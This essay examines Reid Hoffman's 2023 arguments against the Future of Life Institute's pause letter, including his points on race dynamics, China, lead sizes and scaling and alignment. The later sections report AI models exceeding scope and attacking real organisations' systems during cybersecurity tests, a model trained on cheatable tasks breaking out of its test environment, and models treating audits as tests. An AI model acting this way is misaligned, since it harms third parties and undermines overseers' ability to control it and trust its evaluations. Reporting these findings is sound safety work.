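# Reid Hoffman's opposition to the 2023 AI pause letter

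## What did the pause letter ask for, and what did Hoffman say about it?

Reid Hoffman is an American technology investor who co-founded LinkedIn, the professional networking site. In 2015 he was among the first to invest in OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) in late March of that year, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest language model open to the public. The letter called on AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Through 2023 Hoffman argued against it publicly and with growing impatience.

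Hoffman objected mainly that careful developers would stop while others carried on, that larger models were easier to make safe, and that delay would keep AI's benefits from people who needed them. The strength of these objections depends a lot on what the signatories wanted stopped, which was less than one might guess from Hoffman's comments.

### The terms of the pause

The letter's central demand was that all AI labs immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Training is the process of building a model from data, before it is deployed for people to use. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange one quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

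The signatories wanted labs and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers would focus on making existing models more accurate, easier to interpret and better aligned, meaning more likely to do what their developers and users intend. At the same time, developers would work with policymakers on dedicated regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, audits and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

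Most AI work would have continued during the pause. The signatories wrote that they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", and the Future of Life Institute explained this a few days later in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). Products already on the market could stay there, and research in general could continue. The pause was for the "very small pool of actors" with the means to train anything bigger than GPT-4. ChatGPT would have stayed up, and any company could have kept building on GPT-4. A lab whose best model was weaker than GPT-4 could even have kept training until it caught up.

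The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI said in its FAQ that the total computation in a training run is a decent proxy, and that a pause could apply above some threshold. But OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took, so nobody outside the company could have said exactly where that threshold was. FLI also conceded that the wider programme of regulation and oversight would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped that companies racing each other would use the pause to coordinate, and that the call itself would build political will.

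The signatories wanted a pause because, they said, labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. They thought decisions of this size should not fall to "unelected tech leaders". OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before starting to train future systems, and the signatories replied, "That point is now".

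FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the heads of several AI non-profits and with experts such as Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Everyone else saw it only when FLI asked them to sign. Bengio and Russell signed, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. FLI's list of prominent names includes three research scientists from Google's AI lab DeepMind but nobody from OpenAI.

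The letter had more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March, according to *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023). FLI's copy of the letter shows 27,565 by 5 May, and *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development as ‘foolish’* (Prakash, 2023) reported more than 33,000 by September. Some early signatures were false, because the letter reached social media before FLI meant to publish it and people maliciously added the names of others who had never signed. FLI then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list. It also acknowledged that not all of the real signatories agreed with every word.

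### Hoffman's stakes

Hoffman was close to the sort of person the signatories had in mind when they complained about unelected tech leaders. In *Impromptu*, a book that credits GPT-4 as co-author, Hoffman (2023) says he was one of OpenAI's original funders and sits on Microsoft's board. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and announced $10 billion more in January 2023. Hoffman had been using GPT-4 since July 2022, about eight months before the public could.

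He had also sat on OpenAI's board for several years, though by the spring of 2023 he spoke of that in the past tense. He was a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock and had co-founded Inflection AI, a competitor of OpenAI, with Mustafa Suleyman, who ran it. Inflection launched a personal chatbot, Pi, at the start of May 2023. Prakash reported that in June it raised $1.3 billion from backers including Microsoft, Bill Gates and the chipmaker Nvidia. By December it was valued at $4 billion, according to *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to ‘fumble the future’* (Sternlicht, 2023).

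A pause would fairly clearly have hurt OpenAI and Microsoft, since the next OpenAI model was the kind of system the signatories wanted to delay. The effect on Inflection is harder to judge, because it was a young company that had yet to match GPT-4 and might have gained from a six-month pause by the leader. On balance, Hoffman probably had more to lose from a pause than to gain. He was open about his ties to these companies, and they do not make his arguments wrong.

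Hoffman had ties to some of the people who signed the letter. He and Musk had both worked at PayPal. He was also funding the Earth Species Project, which aims to decode animal communication, and one of its co-founders, Aza Raskin, signed the letter.

### *Impromptu*, the book that came first

Hoffman published *Impromptu* in mid-March 2023, before the letter was public, so the book is not a reply to it. He deals with regulation and risk mainly in the chapter "Homo Techne" and the conclusion, and does not discuss a pause in training in either. The bans he mentions are of a different kind, such as the decisions by school administrators in New York City, Oakland and Seattle to keep ChatGPT out of their schools.

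The book does supply the outlook behind everything he said later. Its main idea is "amplification". Hoffman wants people to treat a system like GPT-4 as a co-pilot that extends what they can do, with human judgment still in charge, and he thinks people have to choose this. In Fortune's *Why Reid Hoffman believes A.I. should stand for ‘amplification intelligence’* (2023), he proposed that the word replace "artificial" in the name of the field. On his website, he sums up the book as a journey to a future where AI is "not a threat, but a partner".

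Hoffman has proposed renaming our species "Homo techne". He argues that our ancestors used tools millions of years before they had modern brains, and that tool use helped those brains develop, so technology is what makes people human. He concludes that people in 2060 will arguably be more human than people today because new technology will have changed them. This belief may explain why he later called a pause "anti-humanist".

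On risk, the book is more moderate than the label "accelerationist" (someone who wants AI developed faster) might suggest. Hoffman writes that "Zero risk is only possible in a world where there is zero progress", and he says the same of zero regulation. He points out that more than 400 Americans a day hurt themselves in baths and showers, so there are building codes for bathrooms, but people still bathe. Texting drivers cause nearly 400,000 injuries a year in the United States, and the country has banned texting at the wheel without giving up phones. He wants the same approach for AI, which is to release it, see what goes wrong and then write rules. He fears a "reactionary, top-down, legislate-fast-and-break-things mindset".

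Hoffman is blunter about speed. He says pre-emptive bans on algorithms are "a great way to lock in the status quo", including its injustices. He argues that problems on the scale of climate change need solutions on the same scale, so "Big Tech actually needs to get bigger". He wants to speed up innovation in energy, transport, healthcare and education, and "in everything, really".

Hoffman's own nightmare is a rich and stable world, rather than extinction. He would not count such a world as a success if AI picked people's diets and homes and told them when to have children, and nobody decided much of anything.

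The book's conclusion has two surprising links to the letter. One of the critics Hoffman mentions is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had complained of a "Wild West" in which anyone could release a chatbot. Marcus soon signed the letter. Hoffman also quotes the same OpenAI essay as the letter, but he chose a line in favour of independent audits before a company releases a new system, while the letter quotes the line about independent review before a company starts to train one.

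In *Impromptu*, Hoffman describes AI systems becoming safer through use: millions of people try a system, the sceptics among them look for its faults, and the developer fixes what they find. This is usually called iterative deployment. A pause on training bigger models would have let this process continue for every model already released, and would only have kept the next, larger model out of it.

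### From "mistaken" to "foolish"

Hoffman discussed the letter on CNBC's "Squawk Box" about a week after it appeared. CoinGape's *LinkedIn Cofounder Criticizes Elon Musk For Stance On AI Tech* dates the remarks to the Wednesday of the following week, which would be 5 April. TweakTown's *LinkedIn co-founder comes out against Elon Musk and his mentality towards AI* quotes him most fully. Hoffman said much of the letter was well-intentioned but called it "broadly a mistaken effort", because larger models "train to align better with human interests", so slowing down would be less safe. He also suspected that some supporters wanted everyone else to slow down so that they could speed up. He may have been thinking of Musk, as he was a few weeks later at the Milken Institute's Global Conference, where, the Tesla news site Teslarati reported, he pointed out that Musk was hiring an AI team while signing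 the letter.

The most informative of Hoffman's 2023 statements is probably Conversations with Tyler's *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI* (2023), a podcast interview that the economist Tyler Cowen recorded with him on 9 May. In it, Hoffman called himself "an advocate for acceleration" and summed up his advice as "do not pause". He told Cowen that he had given similar advice in Washington to Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, recommending that they treat the "slow down" narrative as "actually dangerous". He thought it was better to ask which specific things the country needed protection from, above all AI in the hands of bad people. Both officials' views would have counted if the government had ever considered the moratorium the signatories wanted.

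Hoffman did not support a general halt to bigger training runs, but in the same interview he favored some limits on AI. He thought autonomous systems and self-improving code called for care. If someone told him that a self-evolving bot was loose in the wild, he would say "we should go capture it or kill it today". He thought the maker of a language model should be liable for failures covered by an agreed set of safety tests, such as helping a user build a bomb, and that the user was responsible for anything beyond those tests. He also considered open-source models less safe than models that a company provides under its own safety rules.

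By September 13, when he spoke at the CogX Festival in London, Hoffman had lost patience with the proposal. Prakash reported that he called it "a little foolish" and then "an anti-humanist maneuver", and agreed that he was an accelerationist. He seems to have objected to the moral claim as much as the policy. City AM's *Linkedin founder slams efforts to rein in AI as ‘anti-humanist’* quotes him asking whether only those who back a six-month pause are supposed to "care about humanity".

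Some of what Hoffman said at CogX does not fit the letter very well. He scoffed at the idea that a letter could get "every human being" to stop, and he spoke of a "blanket" pause. The signatories had asked a handful of labs to stop one activity, and wanted governments to step in if the labs did not.

His comparison with cars has a similar problem. He said that if people had refused to drive until someone invented seat belts and crumple zones, the audience would have arrived by horse and carriage. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to stop people using AI, but the signatories were content to leave GPT-4 in use. The comparison is a stronger reply to their demand that future systems be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", because no early car would have met that standard.

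Late in 2023, Hoffman talked less about the pause and more about what he would accept instead. The Computer History Museum's *Humanity + AI* (2023) reports that at an event on 30 October he called himself a techno-optimist rather than a techno-utopian, and asked for guardrails against terrorists and criminals, whom he considered a more real threat than super-intelligent robots. On 12 December, at a *Fortune* conference, he said the important thing was "to not fumble the future". Sternlicht also reports that he called President Biden's October executive order on AI a "very good start" and "exactly the kind of approach" to take. The order required leading developers to share the results of their safety tests with the federal government.

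This is close to the oversight that the letter's signatories also demanded. Hoffman could accept much of their list, but not the pause at the top of it.

### The other statement he did not sign

Another interview is easy to misquote. In autumn 2023, Jeff Berman, whose company produces Hoffman's podcast, interviewed him for Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman confronts the AI critics*. The transcript has a section headed "Why Reid Hoffman didn’t sign the letter urging AI labs to pause development". Berman asked about the pause letter, which he identified as the open letter Musk and Wozniak had signed. Hoffman answered about a different document, "a statement that a bunch of my friends signed earlier this year", to the effect that AI was an existential risk along with climate change.

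That can only be the extinction-risk statement, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published in May 2023. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not ask anyone to stop anything. Hoffman mentioned climate change by mistake.

Hoffman called the statement naive. He granted that AI "can be an existential risk", but thought it was also among the technologies that do the most good, since it could help with climate change and would be essential for monitoring and stopping future pandemics. This is a rather weak reason not to sign. Someone can expect enormous benefits from AI and still want its worst risk near the top of the agenda, and the statement is consistent with that view. Hoffman's complaint is about emphasis, and it fits with what he had told Berman a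 few minutes earlier, that critics were keeping medical help from people without a doctor by dwelling on dangers.

Hoffman's answer shows that his opposition to the pause was not based on a belief that catastrophe was impossible. But the answer does not explain why he opposed the pause, though the heading in the transcript may suggest that it does.

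## Would a pause have handed the lead to less careful developers and to China?

Hoffman's main objection to the letter was that the wrong people would obey it. He put this most clearly in Clearer Thinking's *Is AI development moving too fast or not fast enough?* (2023), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg that came out on 15 June 2023. Hoffman said he had contacted friends who were calling for a pause and offered them "a simple syllogism". It goes roughly like this:

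1. The developers who care about AI's effect on society hear the call and stop.
2. The other developers do not stop.
3. So the others gain ground, and have more say in what AI becomes.

Hoffman left the last step for his friends to work out, by asking what they thought the "net outcome" of their call would be.

A pause would have handed the lead to less careful developers only if three other things were true. First, the developers in the lead had to be the careful ones. Hoffman thought they were. He said the current leaders had "very deep safety concerns", and that Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection all had people working on safety. Second, some developers had to keep going while others paused, because no one would catch up if they all stopped. Third, the rivals had to be able to advance without the leaders, since a rival that mostly copies has less to copy once the leader stops.

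Someone much more pessimistic about AI than Hoffman could accept this argument, because it does not depend on AI being safe. Greenberg asked Hoffman whether he was simply more willing to take risks than the people who wanted a pause, and suggested a 10% chance of catastrophe as an example. Hoffman replied that some people will always find 10% acceptable, or disbelieve the number, or care more about beating someone else, and that they will build the technology whatever anyone else does. He said he would not accept a 1% chance of destroying the planet if he believed the figure. He proposed backing developers who worry about safety, so that they set the standards for everyone else.

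### When China entered the argument

In his June 2023 interview, Hoffman did not say who "the other people" were. He had talked earlier in the interview about criminals who use freely available models. He also mentioned "nation-state issues" but set them aside as "another ball of wax". At CogX that September, he said that bad actors would ignore a pause and leave good ones behind. City AM's account of the speech does not mention China.

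By 31 January 2025, Hoffman was explicit about China. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a model that rivalled one of OpenAI's best. In Goldman (2025), *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI*, he told Fortune that DeepSeek showed how strong the competition from China was, and why it was "crucial for America to continue to be at the forefront".

He repeated the argument in autumn 2025, after another open letter came out, in Center for Humane Technology's *Possible with Reid Hoffman and Aria Finger*. This time he called pause letters "frankly dumb". He said that competition with China was a real issue and not a smokescreen, but he did not think the argument depended on it, because he said he could also name people in American technology who would carry on regardless.

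Hoffman gives China more attention in his essay of 16 September 2026, *AI for All Americans*. He writes that an absolute moratorium "by the well-intentioned" would shift power to less accountable hands and give bad actors and hostile nations "like China" more influence over systems that Americans depend on (Hoffman, 2026). He says that the alternative, global cooperation, is unrealistic. Although he opposes stopping altogether, he criticises extreme accelerationists for treating any delay as a gift to Beijing, and he welcomes the proposals lab chiefs made that month to slow down.

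The 2023 argument is about carelessness, while the later one is mostly about national power and whose values AI will carry. A Chinese lab could be careful and an American one reckless, in which case the two arguments would favor different labs.

### What the letter's organisers replied

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered this objection before Hoffman made it. In its FAQ of 31 March 2023, FLI replied that the pause concerned only the largest training runs, that six months was "not long enough" for other countries to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by building systems that may be uncontrollable. FLI also believed that the leading labs would like a pause but kept going because of competition, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. Hoffman saw the same competition as a reason a pause would fail.

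Max Tegmark, FLI's president, reported in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023) that the loudest complaint about the pause was "But China!" He doubted that six months would change the outcome of a geopolitical race. He also thought it was the wrong kind of race to want to win, calling it "a suicide race whose only winner is 'it'", where "it" is the AI.

Tegmark (2024) explained the phrase better in *The Hopium Wars*, an essay published that October. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, he says, but in a suicide race both sides lose massively if either one reaches the finish. He thinks the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a suicide race because developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. If America sprints, he writes,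 China will too, and both will cut corners. He was arguing against a strategy favoured by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in which democracies scale up quickly and block their adversaries' access to chips. A month later, when a congressional commission proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, Tegmark (2024) made the same case against it in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*.

This argument works better against racing to AGI than for the 2023 pause. The next systems in 2023 were the successors to GPT-4. Developers have since trained many of those, and having them early has been an ordinary commercial advantage. The signatories could correctly reply that nobody knew beforehand what the next model would be able to do. That is a reason for caution, but it does not show that nobody could win the race.

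Even for AGI, whether to race depends largely on which outcome one fears most. A commenter on Tegmark's essay pointed out that people who worry about AI tend to fear loss of control much more than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who fears authoritarian rule more could accept most of Tegmark's claims about the danger and still want to race.

Tegmark answers the charge that cooperation is utopian with a plan that doesn't start with a treaty. He wants each country to adopt AI safety standards out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft, and he expects the United States and China to coordinate afterwards. Systems that nobody knows how to control would have to wait, like a drug without approval.

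There was some evidence in 2023 that Beijing would slow its own companies down. China required approval for products such as chatbots, and in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* that September, Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, took this as proof that governments can delay AI releases if they want to. He also wanted China to play a leading part in the British government's safety summit that November. But the approval process was for products, whereas the letter was about training, and Aguirre acknowledged that China's rules had implications for surveillance. A government that holds back chatbots for its own reasons might well have refused to hold back research. Still, the approval requirement counts against the idea that only Western developers face restrictions.

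Tegmark and Aguirre were answering a common objection rather than Hoffman in particular. Aza Raskin, who signed the 2023 letter, answered Hoffman in person in the 2025 conversation.

### Would everyone have stopped?

Hoffman's argument counts against a unilateral pause, in which only some developers stop. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's letter had asked for a coordinated pause, in which all the leading developers would stop by agreement or, failing that, by law. Tegmark wrote that "No player can pause alone", which is nearly Hoffman's point.

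So the real disagreement was about whether a coordinated pause could happen, and Hoffman thought it couldn't. In 2025 he told Raskin that people who write these letters are under the illusion that all developers, or even 80% or 90% of them, will slow down at the same time. A legal order is the obvious remedy for partial compliance, but Business Insider reported that he rejected that too at CogX.

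Hoffman has a point about how the signatories framed their request. They called on all labs to pause "immediately" and did not say that a lab could wait until its rivals had agreed. Any lab that complied immediately would have paused alone. A promise to pause once the others had made the same promise would have avoided this, because no lab would have given anything up until all of them did.

FLI cited research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists splice genes from different organisms, as a precedent for a voluntary halt. Scientists stopped some of these experiments over safety fears, and at the 1975 Asilomar conference they agreed on rules for resuming. These competitors did hold back, but they were mostly academics, without investors who had put billions of dollars into being first.

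On the other hand, a pause in 2023 would have needed fewer participants than Hoffman implied. Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. An American law could therefore have covered all the leading developers without China's agreement, though Congress would almost certainly not have passed one in time.

### How much of a lead is six months?

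Suppose every American lab had stopped and China had refused to slow down. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months over the period to December 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. FLI's claim that six months was too short to catch up therefore looks true on average, but only by a month.

Suppose a careful lab has a lead of L months, meaning that its rivals would need L months at their usual pace to reach its current position. It then pauses for six months and makes no progress. Its lead falls to L − 6 if the rivals continue at their usual pace without relying on its work, and stays at L if everyone pauses. If the rivals continue but normally get a share d of their progress from the leader's published methods or its models' outputs, they lose that share during the pause. The lead is then L − 6(1 − d), or L − 3 if d = ½. The table uses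 Epoch's shortest, average and longest gaps for L.

| What the rivals do | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 14-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on independently | 2 months behind | 1 month ahead | 8 months ahead |
| Stop as well | 4 months ahead | 7 months ahead | 14 months ahead |
| Carry on, but get half their progress from the leader | 1 month ahead | 4 months ahead | 11 months ahead |

The top row probably overstates how much the leader would have lost, because a paused lab could have continued other research, improved its methods and progressed faster afterward. The bottom row is probably too favorable to the leader, because rivals could have kept using GPT-4 and previously published papers for a while. The middle row is not quite right either. Labs behind GPT-4 could have caught up with it before they had to stop, so even with perfect compliance the leader would have risked being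 matched, though not overtaken.

Hoffman's comments on DeepSeek belong in the bottom row. He told Goldman that, as far as he understood, DeepSeek had needed access to ChatGPT to train its model, and that large models would increasingly be used to train effective smaller ones. If that is right, it weakens his argument, because a pause by the leader would deprive its followers of a source of progress, while faster work by the leader would give them better models to train from. Hoffman instead concluded that America had to stay in front, and a leader is still better off being copied than overtaken. But American labs did not pause between 2023 and 2025, and their lead still averaged only seven months.

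A government can also slow its rivals directly. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and a pause on training would have left those restrictions in place. If they cut the rivals' pace by a third (another made-up number), a six-month pause would shorten the leader's lead by four months instead of six.

None of this shows how big a lead the careful developers need. If a few months determine who permanently controls the technology, the top row of the table is alarming. If not, a one-off loss of up to six months seems acceptable in exchange for agreed safety rules. The syllogism establishes only the direction of the change, and most of the disagreement is about its size.

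### Greenberg's first objection: open models follow anyway

Greenberg raised a problem that would exist with or without a pause. Even if the best labs keep their models behind a service they can monitor, he said, others will release open-source models that are perhaps a year behind, and nobody can stop them. (The more exact term is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.) In that case, having careful developers in the lead gives the world about a year before everyone has the technology, including the people Hoffman worried about.

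Hoffman first explained that he preferred models that run as a service because users cannot retrain them to strip out the safeguards, and the company can search its logs for people trying to build a weapon. Greenberg said this missed his point, since open models would exist anyway. Hoffman fully agreed, and said that to some degree "we have to live with it". He added that careful developers could use their newer, larger models for defence, for example to recognise phishing messages that criminals write with older ones. When Greenberg objected that attackers would move to whichever channel was unprotected, Hoffman suggested an assistant on each person's phone that watched over both email and texts. He admitted that this would not deal with everything.

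This is a fairly good answer for phishing, where the defence can run on every phone and an occasional failure is tolerable. It is much weaker for an attack that needs to succeed only once, such as the bomb-making the two had discussed a few minutes earlier.

Greenberg's estimate of a year has held up well, and if anything it overstated the leaders' advantage. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were, on average, three months behind the best models overall. In May 2026 it estimated that the gap with closed models, which only their developers can run, had averaged four months since January. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with private data. The private-test figure is probably the better guide, because developers can train on public test questions,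 deliberately or not.

Some of the open-weight models closest to the frontier are Chinese, so the two gaps overlap. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model at the time. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Companies tend to choose benchmarks that flatter them, but a model that anyone can download was at least competitive with both US models.

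These figures support both men's arguments. With a gap of three to ten months, a careful lab that paused alone for six months could lose most or all of its lead over models that criminals can run, as Hoffman feared. But the lead is short even when nobody pauses, so it provides weak protection, as Greenberg suspected. The figures are from 2025 and 2026, so they are better evidence about a pause now than about one in 2023.

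### Greenberg's second objection: the most worried people are not building AI

Greenberg also questioned whether the leaders were the careful ones. He said the people most worried about AI think that anyone trying to build it has already shown a lack of concern. But he granted that staff at OpenAI and DeepMind had at least heard the arguments about safety, while some other labs might not care at all.

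Hoffman replied that many of those who "beat the drum most loudly" about safety were building AI themselves. He saw this as a messiah complex, the belief that AI will be safe only if "I build it". He preferred to work with people who consult others and turn their concerns into things they can monitor. That is a sensible way to choose between developers, but it does not answer people who think nobody should be building these systems yet. His own position was also close to the one he mocked, since he too thought AI would be safer if the right people built it first, although he had a group in mind rather than one man.

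Tegmark, one of the letter's organisers, thought commercial and geopolitical pressure made it hard for well-meaning people to hold back. He wrote in 2023 that he believed the heads of the AGI companies had the best intentions, but that the industry had broken every rule on what he considered the traditional list of precautions: do not teach a powerful AI to code, do not connect it to the internet, do not let outside programmers build on it freely, and do not start an arms race.

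Raskin told Hoffman that "incentives eat intentions", a lesson he took from inventing infinite scroll, which lets a web page continue endlessly. Hoffman agreed that this happens "at scale". This is a fairly large concession, because the leading AI companies operate at enormous scale. If incentives override intentions at those companies, which one leads matters less than what the race rewards.

But Hoffman still took the race as given. He wanted critics to propose ways to improve the odds while several groups competed, and he had no objection to people rallying behind the call for better control of AI, which he associated with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Raskin would not simply say he was for a pause, and talked about finding a new way to coordinate. He replied to the syllogism without going through it step by step, saying that people who say they have to beat China imagine they are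 racing towards a weapon they can control, and that nobody has yet shown they can.

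## Would a pause have made AI less safe and delayed its benefits?

Hoffman would still have opposed the pause if every leading lab had joined it. He expected larger models to be safer than GPT-4, thought many faults are discovered only in use, and did not want to delay AI's benefits.

### Are larger models easier to align?

Hoffman told CNBC in April 2023 that larger models "train to align better". Two months later, on Clearer Thinking, he rated the evidence for this "a little bit better than a hypothesis" and a little worse than a proof. He did not name a study, and the several relevant ones published by then had mixed results.

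The best support for Hoffman came from Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The researchers paid 324 American crowdworkers to talk to AI assistants and try to make them say something harmful. The crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts and rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers also scored the assistants' replies with a separate model, which they had trained on people's judgments of which of two replies was more harmful.

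The assistants came in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and in four versions. One was a plain language model, and another had a prompt full of examples of good behaviour. A third wrote 16 replies each time and showed only the two with the highest scores. The fourth had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which here meant further training to produce replies that the scoring model rated highly.

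By those scores, the RLHF assistants became harder to attack as they grew, while size made little difference to the other versions. Developers were using RLHF on their chatbots by 2023, so Hoffman could fairly say that the trend applied to the models people cared about. But the trend disappeared in the attackers' own ratings. The RLHF assistants had also been trained to improve the same scores that showed the trend, and each was trained with a scoring model of its own size, so the larger assistants also had larger scoring models. Choosing the best of 16 replies worked at least as well as RLHF at every size, although the assistants that used this method were often harmless because they dodged the question.

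Larger models could also be less truthful. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions for *TruthfulQA* that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The best model they tested answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. A model that is better at imitating text from the web will also be better at imitating the superstitions in that text. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 explained what a mirror is, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

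Lin and colleagues had removed some questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which biased the test against that model. But they found the same pattern in other model families. The more important limitation is that these models had learned mostly by imitation, without the human feedback that developers later added.

OpenAI researchers had tested the effect of that feedback in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They hired 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's attempts, then trained versions of GPT-3 on both. People preferred the answers of a retrained version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the retrained version also had 175 billion, people preferred its answers 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer had to stick to a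 text the user supplied, the retrained models invented facts about half as often as the original (21% against 41%).

So the evidence in 2023 supported a narrower claim than Hoffman's. Size might help if developers also trained the model on human feedback, and the feedback could matter more than a hundredfold difference in size. A pause would have delayed the next increase in size, but developers could have kept improving the feedback, and the letter's signatories wanted them to spend the six months on that kind of work.

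### Greenberg's two curves

Greenberg was willing to grant that alignment gets easier as models grow, but he pointed out that failures also get more dangerous, so there are "two curves" to watch. A slightly misaligned chatbot might repeat a dangerous recipe already online. A more capable one might help the user solve practical problems, and a still more capable one might carry out much of the plan itself.

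The expected harm from a model is roughly the chance that it fails multiplied by the damage each failure does. To take invented numbers, if a new model failed half as often as the old one but each failure did ten times the damage, it would be better aligned but its expected harm would be five times as high. Hoffman's argument therefore depended on the failure rate falling faster than the damage rose. The 2022 experiments could not have shown this because they measured only how bad a chatbot's responses were.

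Hoffman called this "a great point". He said his main worry about AI was that it would amplify bad actors, and that the other fears were to some degree "people beating drums to be heard". He wanted deeper safety training alongside the logs and closed models he preferred. Such training is a reasonable answer to misuse, where the model does what a bad person wants. Greenberg's point also covers a model that does damage nobody asked for, which Hoffman said less about.

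### What Anthropic found in 2026

Anthropic's reports on its own models show both curves. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model so far, but that its skill at software and cybersecurity made it more capable of working around restrictions. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), quotes Anthropic's judgment that the model probably posed "the greatest alignment-related risk" of any the company had released.

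The successor, Claude Mythos 5, did not continue the improvement. In June Anthropic rated its behaviour slightly behind Mythos Preview's and ahead of that of most earlier Claude models, which turned out to be generous. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Mythos 5's behaviour worried Anthropic most, because the model carried on despite plenty of evidence that the systems were real.

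The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar experience in tests where it deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In all these tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases.

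Later results support Hoffman's argument better. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes the model as part of the company's strongest release yet for cybersecurity, so in this case a more capable model also behaved better. If Anthropic had stopped at Mythos 5, it would have been left with the less safe model.

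But size is probably not the reason. Anthropic could not trace Mythos 5's behaviour to a single cause, but tentatively credits the improvement to changes in training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes an experiment in which the company kept the model the same and varied the training. Researchers gave a model further training on 80 sets of practice tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to complete its tasks. The same model without the extra training did nothing so severe. This fits Ouyang and colleagues' finding four years earlier that how developers train a model can matter more than its size.

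Anthropic does not usually publish the sizes of its models, so outsiders cannot test Hoffman's exact claim on them. The closest substitute is to compare newer, more capable models with older ones, and it is unclear whether the newer ones are safer overall. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain. The rating stayed at "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

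The tests are also getting harder to trust. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. Three other recent models did so in between 32% and 36% of transcripts. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how this changes the model's behaviour. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, some of the apparent progress in alignment is not real.

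Anthropic also has direct evidence that stopping can help. In April 2026 it froze all changes to its production training tasks for about a month, because staff were adding tasks faster than they could check them. During the freeze they flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults, including ways to cheat, and put them back only after fixing them. The freeze was voluntary and much smaller than the pause the signatories wanted, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that slowing down makes models less safe.

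### Cars, seat belts and learning by use

Hoffman's second argument is that people make a technology safe by using it. On Clearer Thinking he called the car a "two-ton metal death mobile" that kills about 40,000 Americans a year and injures 400,000. He said people know this in a general way and drive anyway, while they keep learning how to make driving safer. He made the same point with the seat belts in his London speech that September. In *Superagency* (2025), which he wrote with Greg Beato, he makes this approach, iterative deployment, a general principle.

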